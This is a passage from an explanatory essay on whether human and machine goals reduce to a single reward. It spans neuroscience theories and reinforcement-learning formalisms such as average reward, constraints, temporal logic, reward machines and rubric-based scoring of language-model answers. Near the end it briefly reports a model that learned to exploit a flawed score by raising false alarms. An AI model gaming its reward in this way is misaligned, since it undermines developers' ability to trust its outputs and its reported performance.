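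If this theory is right, the body's needs explain the reward. The animal still maximises one number, but that number summarises several bodily conditions it has to regulate. The formula must also set how much, say, a degree of warmth counts relative to a gram of sugar. Evolution could have set these weights, because animals that made such trade-offs badly tended to die.

### From thirst to law school

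Juechems and Summerfield extend the idea of setpoints to goals such as financial security or becoming a lawyer. A student who wants to maximise reward would have to compare an enormous number of possible futures. They think it is more realistic that the student first chooses to become a lawyer, then acts to reduce the distance to that goal by studying for exams and applying to law school.

Taxi drivers tend to go home once they have earned a certain amount, even on days when customers are plentiful. If they only wanted to earn as much as possible for their time, they would work longer on good days and less on bad ones.

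Juechems also led an experiment in which people ran a virtual zoo. Their earnings depended on the number of whichever animal they had fewer of, so a zoo with 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 points. When choosing new animals, people considered both the size of each offer and the imbalance in their zoo. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex correlated with how much each choice restored the balance. But this is weak evidence for setpoints in everyday life, because the payment rule rewarded balance, so someone who cared only about money would also have tried to keep the zoo balanced.

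The theory also does not explain where such goals come from. If people choose a goal because it will be rewarding, and reward is progress towards a goal, the explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that simple needs may lead to more complex goals, and that friends and advertising influence us, but they admit that "we do not know how goals are computed". They also accept that people do some things just because they enjoy them, such as eating more dessert when full.

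In their theory, goals come first and reward measures progress towards them, which reverses the usual reduction of human purpose to reward. A formula could still combine a person's distances from many goals into one number. But it would have to weigh a legal career against a friendship, and evolution is unlikely to have supplied that weighting, and the person may not have one either.

### A mind that evaluates

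Haas accepts that it is unclear where biological rewards come from, but builds a theory of mind that doesn't depend on the answer. Philosophers have often thought of the mind as a thinking machine that represents facts. Haas argues that the mind also continually rates things as better or worse, usually without our noticing, and uses these ratings to choose what to perceive, remember and do.

One piece of evidence comes from binocular rivalry, in which a person whose eyes are shown different pictures usually sees the two alternate. People tend to see a picture first, or for longer, if they associate it with a reward, and the effect reverses for pictures they associate with punishment. People are also better at remembering to do something later if they will be paid for it. People with Parkinson's disease, which damages the brain's reward system, are often worse at remembering to do things later.

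Parkinson's disease provides less direct evidence than rivalry does. It destroys dopamine neurons, and Greenstreet and colleagues found that some dopamine signals relate to movement rather than reward, so the disease may disrupt more than evaluation.

Haas defends only the claim that evaluation is found throughout the mind. Haas also explores the stronger claim that evaluation guides every mental selection, or that thinking depends on evaluation in principle, but doesn't adopt it. One reason is that evolution is messy and has probably left us with some abilities that don't rely on evaluation.

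Even the stronger claim would not reduce human purpose to a single goal, because a mind can evaluate everything in light of its goals and still have many of them. In Haas's account, the value of something depends on what a person is trying to do. Coffee, for example, is valuable to someone who wants a productive morning but not to someone who wants to sleep.

### Reward as evidence

*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tries to keep a single aim without reducing life to pleasure. Reward is supposed to be both an innate signal and our ultimate aim. If it is only the signal, the best life might be spent pressing a button that produces it. If it is the achievement of our considered goals, we have to explain how we acquired those goals, and learning them would seem to require some earlier aim to learn from.

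De Font-Reaulx proposes that the mind pursues a hidden quantity, "basic value", and treats innate reward signals as evidence about it. Similarly, we use light on the retina to judge how far away a tree is, but our judgment is about the tree, not the light. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, because the label is further evidence about its value.

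Temporal-difference learning can still work under this theory if the signal is correct on average, because the errors cancel out over time and the agent learns the right values. But when the signal is sugar and the true aim is healthy eating, the errors don't cancel out, and more experience won't correct them. Saccharin misleads the animals in Keramati and Gutkin's theory in much the same way.

De Font-Reaulx's theory still reduces purpose to one number, but that number is basic value rather than a feeling or a signal. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role, as a quantity that motivates us in proportion to its size, and says that a person could pursue holiness in this sense even if nothing in the world is holy. The definition could fit almost any human life, so we learn little about what people pursue from the claim that they all pursue basic value. The theory also has to explain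 why the mind treats sweetness as evidence of value. If evolution supplied that assumption, something innate still shapes our aims, though we can revise it.

The theory predicts that if pleasure is only evidence, learning that its source is artificial should make us want it less, and a rational agent would have no reason to press the button. Addiction is a difficult case, because many people know that a drug is producing the pleasure and still want it. De Font-Reaulx compares artificial reward to an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its cause. But people with an addiction often have trouble acting on what they know, unlike someone who knows that the two lines in an illusion are the same length.

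## What other ways of stating goals are there, and what do they cost?

Engineers can state a goal in forms other than a discounted sum of rewards, and several of these express goals that no Markov reward can. But methods like value iteration depend on the simple structure of that sum, so a designer who gives it up may also lose efficient planning or a guarantee that the agent will learn.

### Averages, limits and priorities

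The smallest change is to drop the discount and score a policy by its average reward per step in the long run:

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\left[R_1+R_2+\cdots+R_N\right]$$

Maximizing long-run average reward suits work with no natural end, such as running a factory. Suppose one plan earns 9 points a day from the start, while another earns nothing during 1,000 days of rebuilding and 10 points a day afterwards. The rebuilding plan has the higher long-run average. But with a discount factor of 0.99, it would be worth only about 0.04 points, while the other plan would be worth 900.

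The long-run average ignores anything that happens only in a limited period, so a factory that wastes its first million days scores as well as one that wastes none. A tiny difference in probability can also change the average greatly. Suppose two machines each earn 1 point a day, but one has a one-in-a-million chance each day of breaking down permanently. That machine will eventually break, so its average is 0, while the other's is 1. An agent might have to run the machines for a million days to tell them apart. With a discount factor of 0.99, the machines are worth 99.99 and 100 points, so confusing them would hardly matter.

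In a constrained problem, the agent maximises one expected quantity while keeping another within a limit. Suppose a hospital robot can make each delivery by a short route past the bedrooms, which earns 10 points and makes 8 units of noise, or by a long, silent route, which earns 4 points. If the hospital allows an average of 2 units of noise per delivery, the robot should take the short route a quarter of the time. It then earns an average of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5 points, compared with 4 if it always takes the long route.

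As with the weighted sums in the holiday example, subtracting points for noise can't replace the limit. At a penalty of 0.75 points per unit of noise, both routes are worth 4 points, so the robot has no reason to mix them. At any other penalty, it should always take the same route. The hospital's goal violates the independence axiom because it ranks a gamble between the routes, with the right probabilities, above either route alone.

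*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) points out two drawbacks of constraints. The best policy may have to act at random, and it may depend on where the agent started. If the hospital robot starts in a ward where leaving makes 1 unit of noise, it has only 1 unit left and can take the short route only an eighth of the time. Two robots at the same junction may need different policies if they started in different places. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is best from every starting point.

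Lexicographic priorities keep more of this structure. The agent compares options by its first priority and uses the second only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. In 1954, Melvin Hausner proved that if a ranking of gambles meets the three axioms of expected utility other than continuity, each gamble can be assigned a list of utilities, and the first entry where two lists differ determines which gamble ranks higher.

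Shakerinava and colleagues consider an agent for which any gamble that risks one disastrous outcome, such as a serious injury, is worse than any gamble that doesn't. Two numbers are then enough to rank every option: the probability of avoiding the disaster, and the expected utility if the agent avoids it. A route with a 1% risk of injury ranks below a route with none, whatever the delivery is worth. If two routes are equally dangerous, the agent takes the one with the higher expected utility.

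They also compare ways of sending a robot past an unsafe area. The robot may cut through the area to save time if it is penalised for distance travelled inside, or if the limit on that distance is above zero. It goes round if the limit is zero or safety has strict priority.

Their main theorem guarantees a deterministic policy that is best from every starting point, as long as the agent discounts every priority. It does not directly cover the example of the disastrous outcome, because the probability of safety is not discounted there.

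A strict priority also makes tiny differences decisive. If leaving the charging dock carries a one-in-a-billion risk of injuring someone, and staying carries none, the robot will never leave. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that such priorities suit only objectives that people would never trade off, and that these may be uncommon. They also note that an ordinary reward may be enough when the environment is known. If policies earn between 0 and 100 points and their risks of injury differ by at least 0.1 percentage points whenever they differ, a penalty of more than 100,000 points per injury always puts the safer policy first. A designer who doesn't know the environment can't be sure any penalty is large enough.

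### Good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean accepting any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. For example, an office manager might want coffee by nine on at least 90% of days and not care whether it is on time more often than that.

No expected utility can express this goal. If coffee by nine has utility $a$ and late coffee has utility $b$, a robot that succeeds with probability $p$ has an expected utility of

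$$b + p\,(a-b)$$

If $a$ is larger than $b$, succeeding on 95% of days is better than succeeding on 90%, although the manager doesn't care about the difference. If $a$ equals $b$, never bringing coffee is just as good as always bringing it.

The manager could instead apply the threshold to the expected return, giving a policy a score of 1 if it succeeds at least 90% of the time and 0 otherwise. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* proves that this kind of rule can express goals that can't be expressed by scoring each history and taking the expected value. But the rule gives a learner little guidance, because a policy that succeeds 10% of the time scores the same as one that succeeds 89% of the time. Abel and Ho's table of "goal languages" lists the computational advantages of satisficing as "Unknown".

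The manager could also train the robot with an ordinary reward for coffee by nine and stop training once it succeeds on 90% of days. The threshold would then be part of the manager's procedure, and the robot would still earn more reward by succeeding more often.

### A robot, a coffee machine and a flowerbed

Temporal logic describes how events should unfold, using operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". For example, a designer could write "fetch coffee, deliver it, never cross the flowerbed" as

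$$\Diamond(\text{coffee} \land \Diamond\,\text{office}) \;\land\; \Box\,\neg\,\text{flowerbed}$$

where $\Diamond$ means "eventually", $\Box$ means "always", $\land$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". Every history makes the formula either true or false, and the agent tries to maximise the probability that it is true.

To train a robot on such a goal, a designer can translate it into a reward machine, which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) describe in *Reward Machines*. A reward machine has a limited number of internal states. It moves between them when certain events happen, and its current state determines what the agent earns. This machine, modelled on their example of delivering coffee without breaking any decorations, is enough for the flowerbed task:

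| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-handed | Robot reaches the coffee machine | Carrying | 0 |
| Empty-handed | Robot enters the flowerbed | Failed | 0 |
| Carrying | Robot reaches the office | Delivered | 1 |
| Carrying | Robot enters the flowerbed | Failed | 0 |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged and gives no reward. The task ends at "Delivered" or "Failed", so "never" here means "not before the coffee arrives".

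Suppose a robot has to bring coffee from a machine to an office. A path connects the two through square A, and a shorter way crosses a flowerbed. The robot starts at A without coffee, so it should go towards the machine. When it returns to A with coffee, it should go towards the office. If its policy is deterministic and depends only on its current square, it will always turn the same way at A, so it will either never fetch the coffee or never bring it back along the path.

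As with the coloured lights, the solution is a larger state, here the robot's square together with the machine's state. The reward then depends only on the latest step again, because moving from B to the office earns 1 point if the machine is in the "Carrying" state and 0 if it isn't. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best available returns are:

| Square | Empty-handed | Carrying |
|---|---|---|
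| Coffee machine | – | 0.81 |
| A | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.656 | 1 |
| Office | 0.590 | – |

At A without coffee, going to the coffee machine is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, and going to B is worth 0.9 × 0.656 = 0.590. At A with coffee, going to B is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and going back to the coffee machine is worth 0.729. At the coffee machine, stepping into the flowerbed is worth 0. The robot can therefore learn the whole task by ordinary value estimation.

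The robot can learn faster if it knows the machine's rules. When it walks from B to the office without coffee, it earns nothing, but it can work out that the same step with coffee would have earned 1 point. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning still finds the best policy in the limit if it uses these imagined experiences, provided it stores a separate value for each state and action and keeps trying them all. They also describe a method that learns each stage of a task separately. It can learn good policies quickly, but it may choose the nearest coffee machine even when another one would make the whole trip shorter.

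A reward machine has a finite number of states, so it can't count without limit. If a robot borrows at most ten cups, the machine can check that all of them have been returned by using one state for each number of missing cups. But if the robot may borrow any number of cups, no finite set of states is enough.

The machine also depends on accurate reports of what has happened. If a sensor falsely reports coffee on 5% of squares, it will make at least one false report in 64% of walks across 20 squares. The machine will then treat an empty-handed robot as if it were carrying coffee. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* that such errors also cause problems when an agent has to learn the machine from experience. In their method, the agent keeps a probability for each machine state and relearns the machine when its experience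 doesn't seem to fit. It performed about as well as methods given a handmade machine, and better than a neural network with memory but no reward machine.

### When the translation is exact

Without discounting, the coffee robot's return is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so its expected return equals its probability of success. This makes the translation exact, but the robot gets no more return for succeeding sooner.

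Discounting gives the robot a reason to hurry, but it also changes the goal. Suppose a wet path reaches the office in three moves but has a 10% chance of making the robot slip into the flowerbed. A dry path is safe but takes six moves. With a discount factor of 0.9, the wet path is worth 0.9 × 0.9² = 0.729 and the dry path is worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590. The robot takes the wet path, although the dry path is more likely to satisfy the formula.

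Raising the discount factor to 0.99 makes the dry path better, since it is worth 0.951 and the wet path 0.882. But if the chance of slipping were only 1%, the wet path would be worth 0.970 and the robot would take it again. For any fixed discount factor below 1, the robot will accept a small enough risk to save three moves. This is a problem for designers who have to choose the reward before they know the risks. Alur, Bansal and colleagues prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that, when an environment's probabilities are unknown, no general method can translate every temporal-logic goal into a discounted reward machine whose best policy is guaranteed to be best for the goal.

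An exact translation is possible with average reward, as long as the reward has memory. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows why memory is necessary, using a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A successful car visits the station and then stays at home forever, so its long-run average is the reward for staying at home. A car that stays at home without ever visiting the station has the same average. A reward machine solves this by giving 1 point per step while the number of visits is exactly one. The successful car then averages 1, and a car that makes no visits or more than one averages 0.

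The paper proves that a suitable reward machine exists for every temporal-logic goal, even if the designer doesn't know the environment's probabilities. The machine has to track the environment's actual states and actions, because reports of events such as "reached the station" are not always enough.

An exact translation doesn't make the goal easy to learn. For some algorithms that learn from discounted rewards, we can calculate in advance a bound on how often they will produce a poor policy. Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have such a bound for goals like "always stay safe" or "eventually arrive". The example of the two factory machines suggests why, since however long a learner experiments, it may miss a danger that is rare but certain to occur eventually. The 2024 paper proves that an algorithm can approach the best policy for a temporal-logic goal, but only in the limit.

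Discounting the logic is one way to restore the bound. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) studies formulas in which later events count for less, so a small change in the environment's probabilities has only a small effect. If every part of a formula uses the same discount, a finite reward machine can express it. But discounting weakens "always", because a violation in the distant future hardly matters.

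### Goals as programs

A computer program that reads a history and returns a score can express a wider range of goals than a reward machine, because a program can also count. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent single-player games in a virtual bedroom full of toys. They translated 98 of the games by hand into a small programming language. One part of each program describes how to play, such as by throwing a ball from the rug into a bin, and another part scores what the player did.

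Programs also show which parts different goals share. The five most common patterns, such as holding a ball and then throwing it, made up almost half of all pattern occurrences in the games, but half of the 126 distinct patterns appeared only once. Davidson and colleagues used the programs to build a system that invents new games. When its games had the same general features as human games, people rated the two about equally for fun and human-likeness.

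This shows that programs can express some varied and imaginative goals, but it is weak evidence that a score can express every goal. The researchers told people to include a scoring system and left out games that were unclear or too complicated to translate. They also write that it isn't obvious how to turn "I want to do well in school" into a program. A designer could write one that adds up exam results, but someone would first have to decide whether doing well means getting good exam results.

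Programs can also be harder to optimise. A robot can learn a value for each state of a small reward machine, but a program that counts without limit can have infinitely many internal states. Davidson and colleagues tested whether programs could describe and generate goals, so their results don't show how easily an agent could learn to achieve those goals.

### What each form leaves out

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* compares 17 ways of stating goals. For each pair, it asks whether one can express every ranking of policies that the other can. Here are some of the gaps it identifies, with examples:

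| Form | A goal it can't express | Forms that can |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward, with or without a reward machine | Any risk of a permanent breakdown, however small, is as bad as certain breakdown | Average reward, temporal logic |
| Average reward | Start with the right move | Discounted reward, temporal logic |
| Temporal logic | In a predictable environment, route 1 is best, route 2 is second and route 3 is worst | Discounted reward, average reward |

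Temporal logic fails in the last case because each route makes a formula either true or false, and two values aren't enough to rank three routes.

Average reward and Markov reward can each express goals that the other can't, although Abel and Ho's table lists average reward as more expressive. Some of the 17 forms can express almost any ranking, but the researchers suspect these are too difficult to optimise in general. They did not measure that difficulty, and they considered only policies that depend on the current state alone, such as a robot always behaving the same way at A. Their results therefore help a designer rule out forms that can't express a goal, but don't show which of the remaining forms an agent could learn from.

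### Combining goals

People often build a new goal from old ones, such as running a marathon without getting injured. An agent that tries to do this by blending what it has learned for each goal can fail. Abel and Ho give the example of a rat that knows two paths to a big piece of cheese, one past a small blue piece on one side and one past a small pink piece on the other. If the rat averages the two paths, it walks straight to the big cheese and misses both small ones. To get all three pieces, it has to combine the goals first and then plan a new path.

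Abel and Ho also describe a Boolean algebra for goals by Geraud Nangue Tasse and colleagues, which lets a designer combine rewards with "and", "or" and "not" under certain assumptions. For example, when a reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, "and" takes the smaller of two rewards, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts the reward from 1. If a robot should finish in a room that has a window and is quiet, a quiet study with a window gets 1, while a noisy kitchen with a window gets 0.

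Combining values this way can go wrong even when combining rewards doesn't. Suppose the left corridor leads to the noisy kitchen and to a quiet cellar with no window, while the right corridor leads to the study. Without discounting, going left has a value of 1 for finding a window and 1 for finding quiet, so the smaller value is 1, the same as for going right. But no room on the left has both. The robot can avoid this mistake by keeping separate predictions for each room and combining the rewards room by room.

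With graded scores, taking the smaller of two also requires an exchange rate between them.

Reward machines can also combine goals, but each extra errand to track doubles the number of states, as each extra room did for the cleaning robot.

### From written rules to a score

Developers of language models often describe the behaviour they want in ordinary prose. They may also write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should or shouldn't contain. To train a model on a rubric, they need a judge, often another language model, to give each answer a numerical score.

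Suppose a user reports chest pain, and the rubric gives 4 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 2 for asking about medication and 2 for using plain language, but subtracts 4 for inventing a drug dose. The developer divides the total by 8, the highest possible score. A dangerous answer that does all four things gets (8 − 4)/8 = 0.5. A safe but curt answer that only tells the user to call an ambulance gets the same reward, 4/8 = 0.5.

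The developer could fix this by giving 0 to any answer with an invented dose, whatever else it contains. The developer could also let the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall mark. The weights would then be unwritten, but the judge would still have to decide how much each fault matters. In either case, a method like GRPO receives only the final scores, not the reasons for them.

Training on a rubric still reduces goals to one number, but the reduction happens during scoring. The written rules can include reasons, exceptions and conflicting values. The judge and the scoring rule then have to settle those conflicts for every answer.

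Moving the reduction can still help. A judge that reads the conversation can weigh bluntness against kindness differently for a grieving relative and for an engineer fixing a fault. People can also read a rubric, object to it and change it more easily than they can change a trained reward model. Silver and Sutton hoped their adjustable rewards would be similarly easy to correct.

The results then depend heavily on how accurately the judge scores, because a model can learn to exploit a flawed score, as Rosu and Wang's auditor did by raising false alarms.

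Developers can use written rules without any reward by putting them in a model's prompt or training the model to imitate answers that follow them. If they do use rewards, they can't preserve a judge's verdict that two answers are incomparable. They could leave that pair out of the training data, but a reward model trained on the remaining pairs would still score both answers, and so rank one above the other or treat them as equal.
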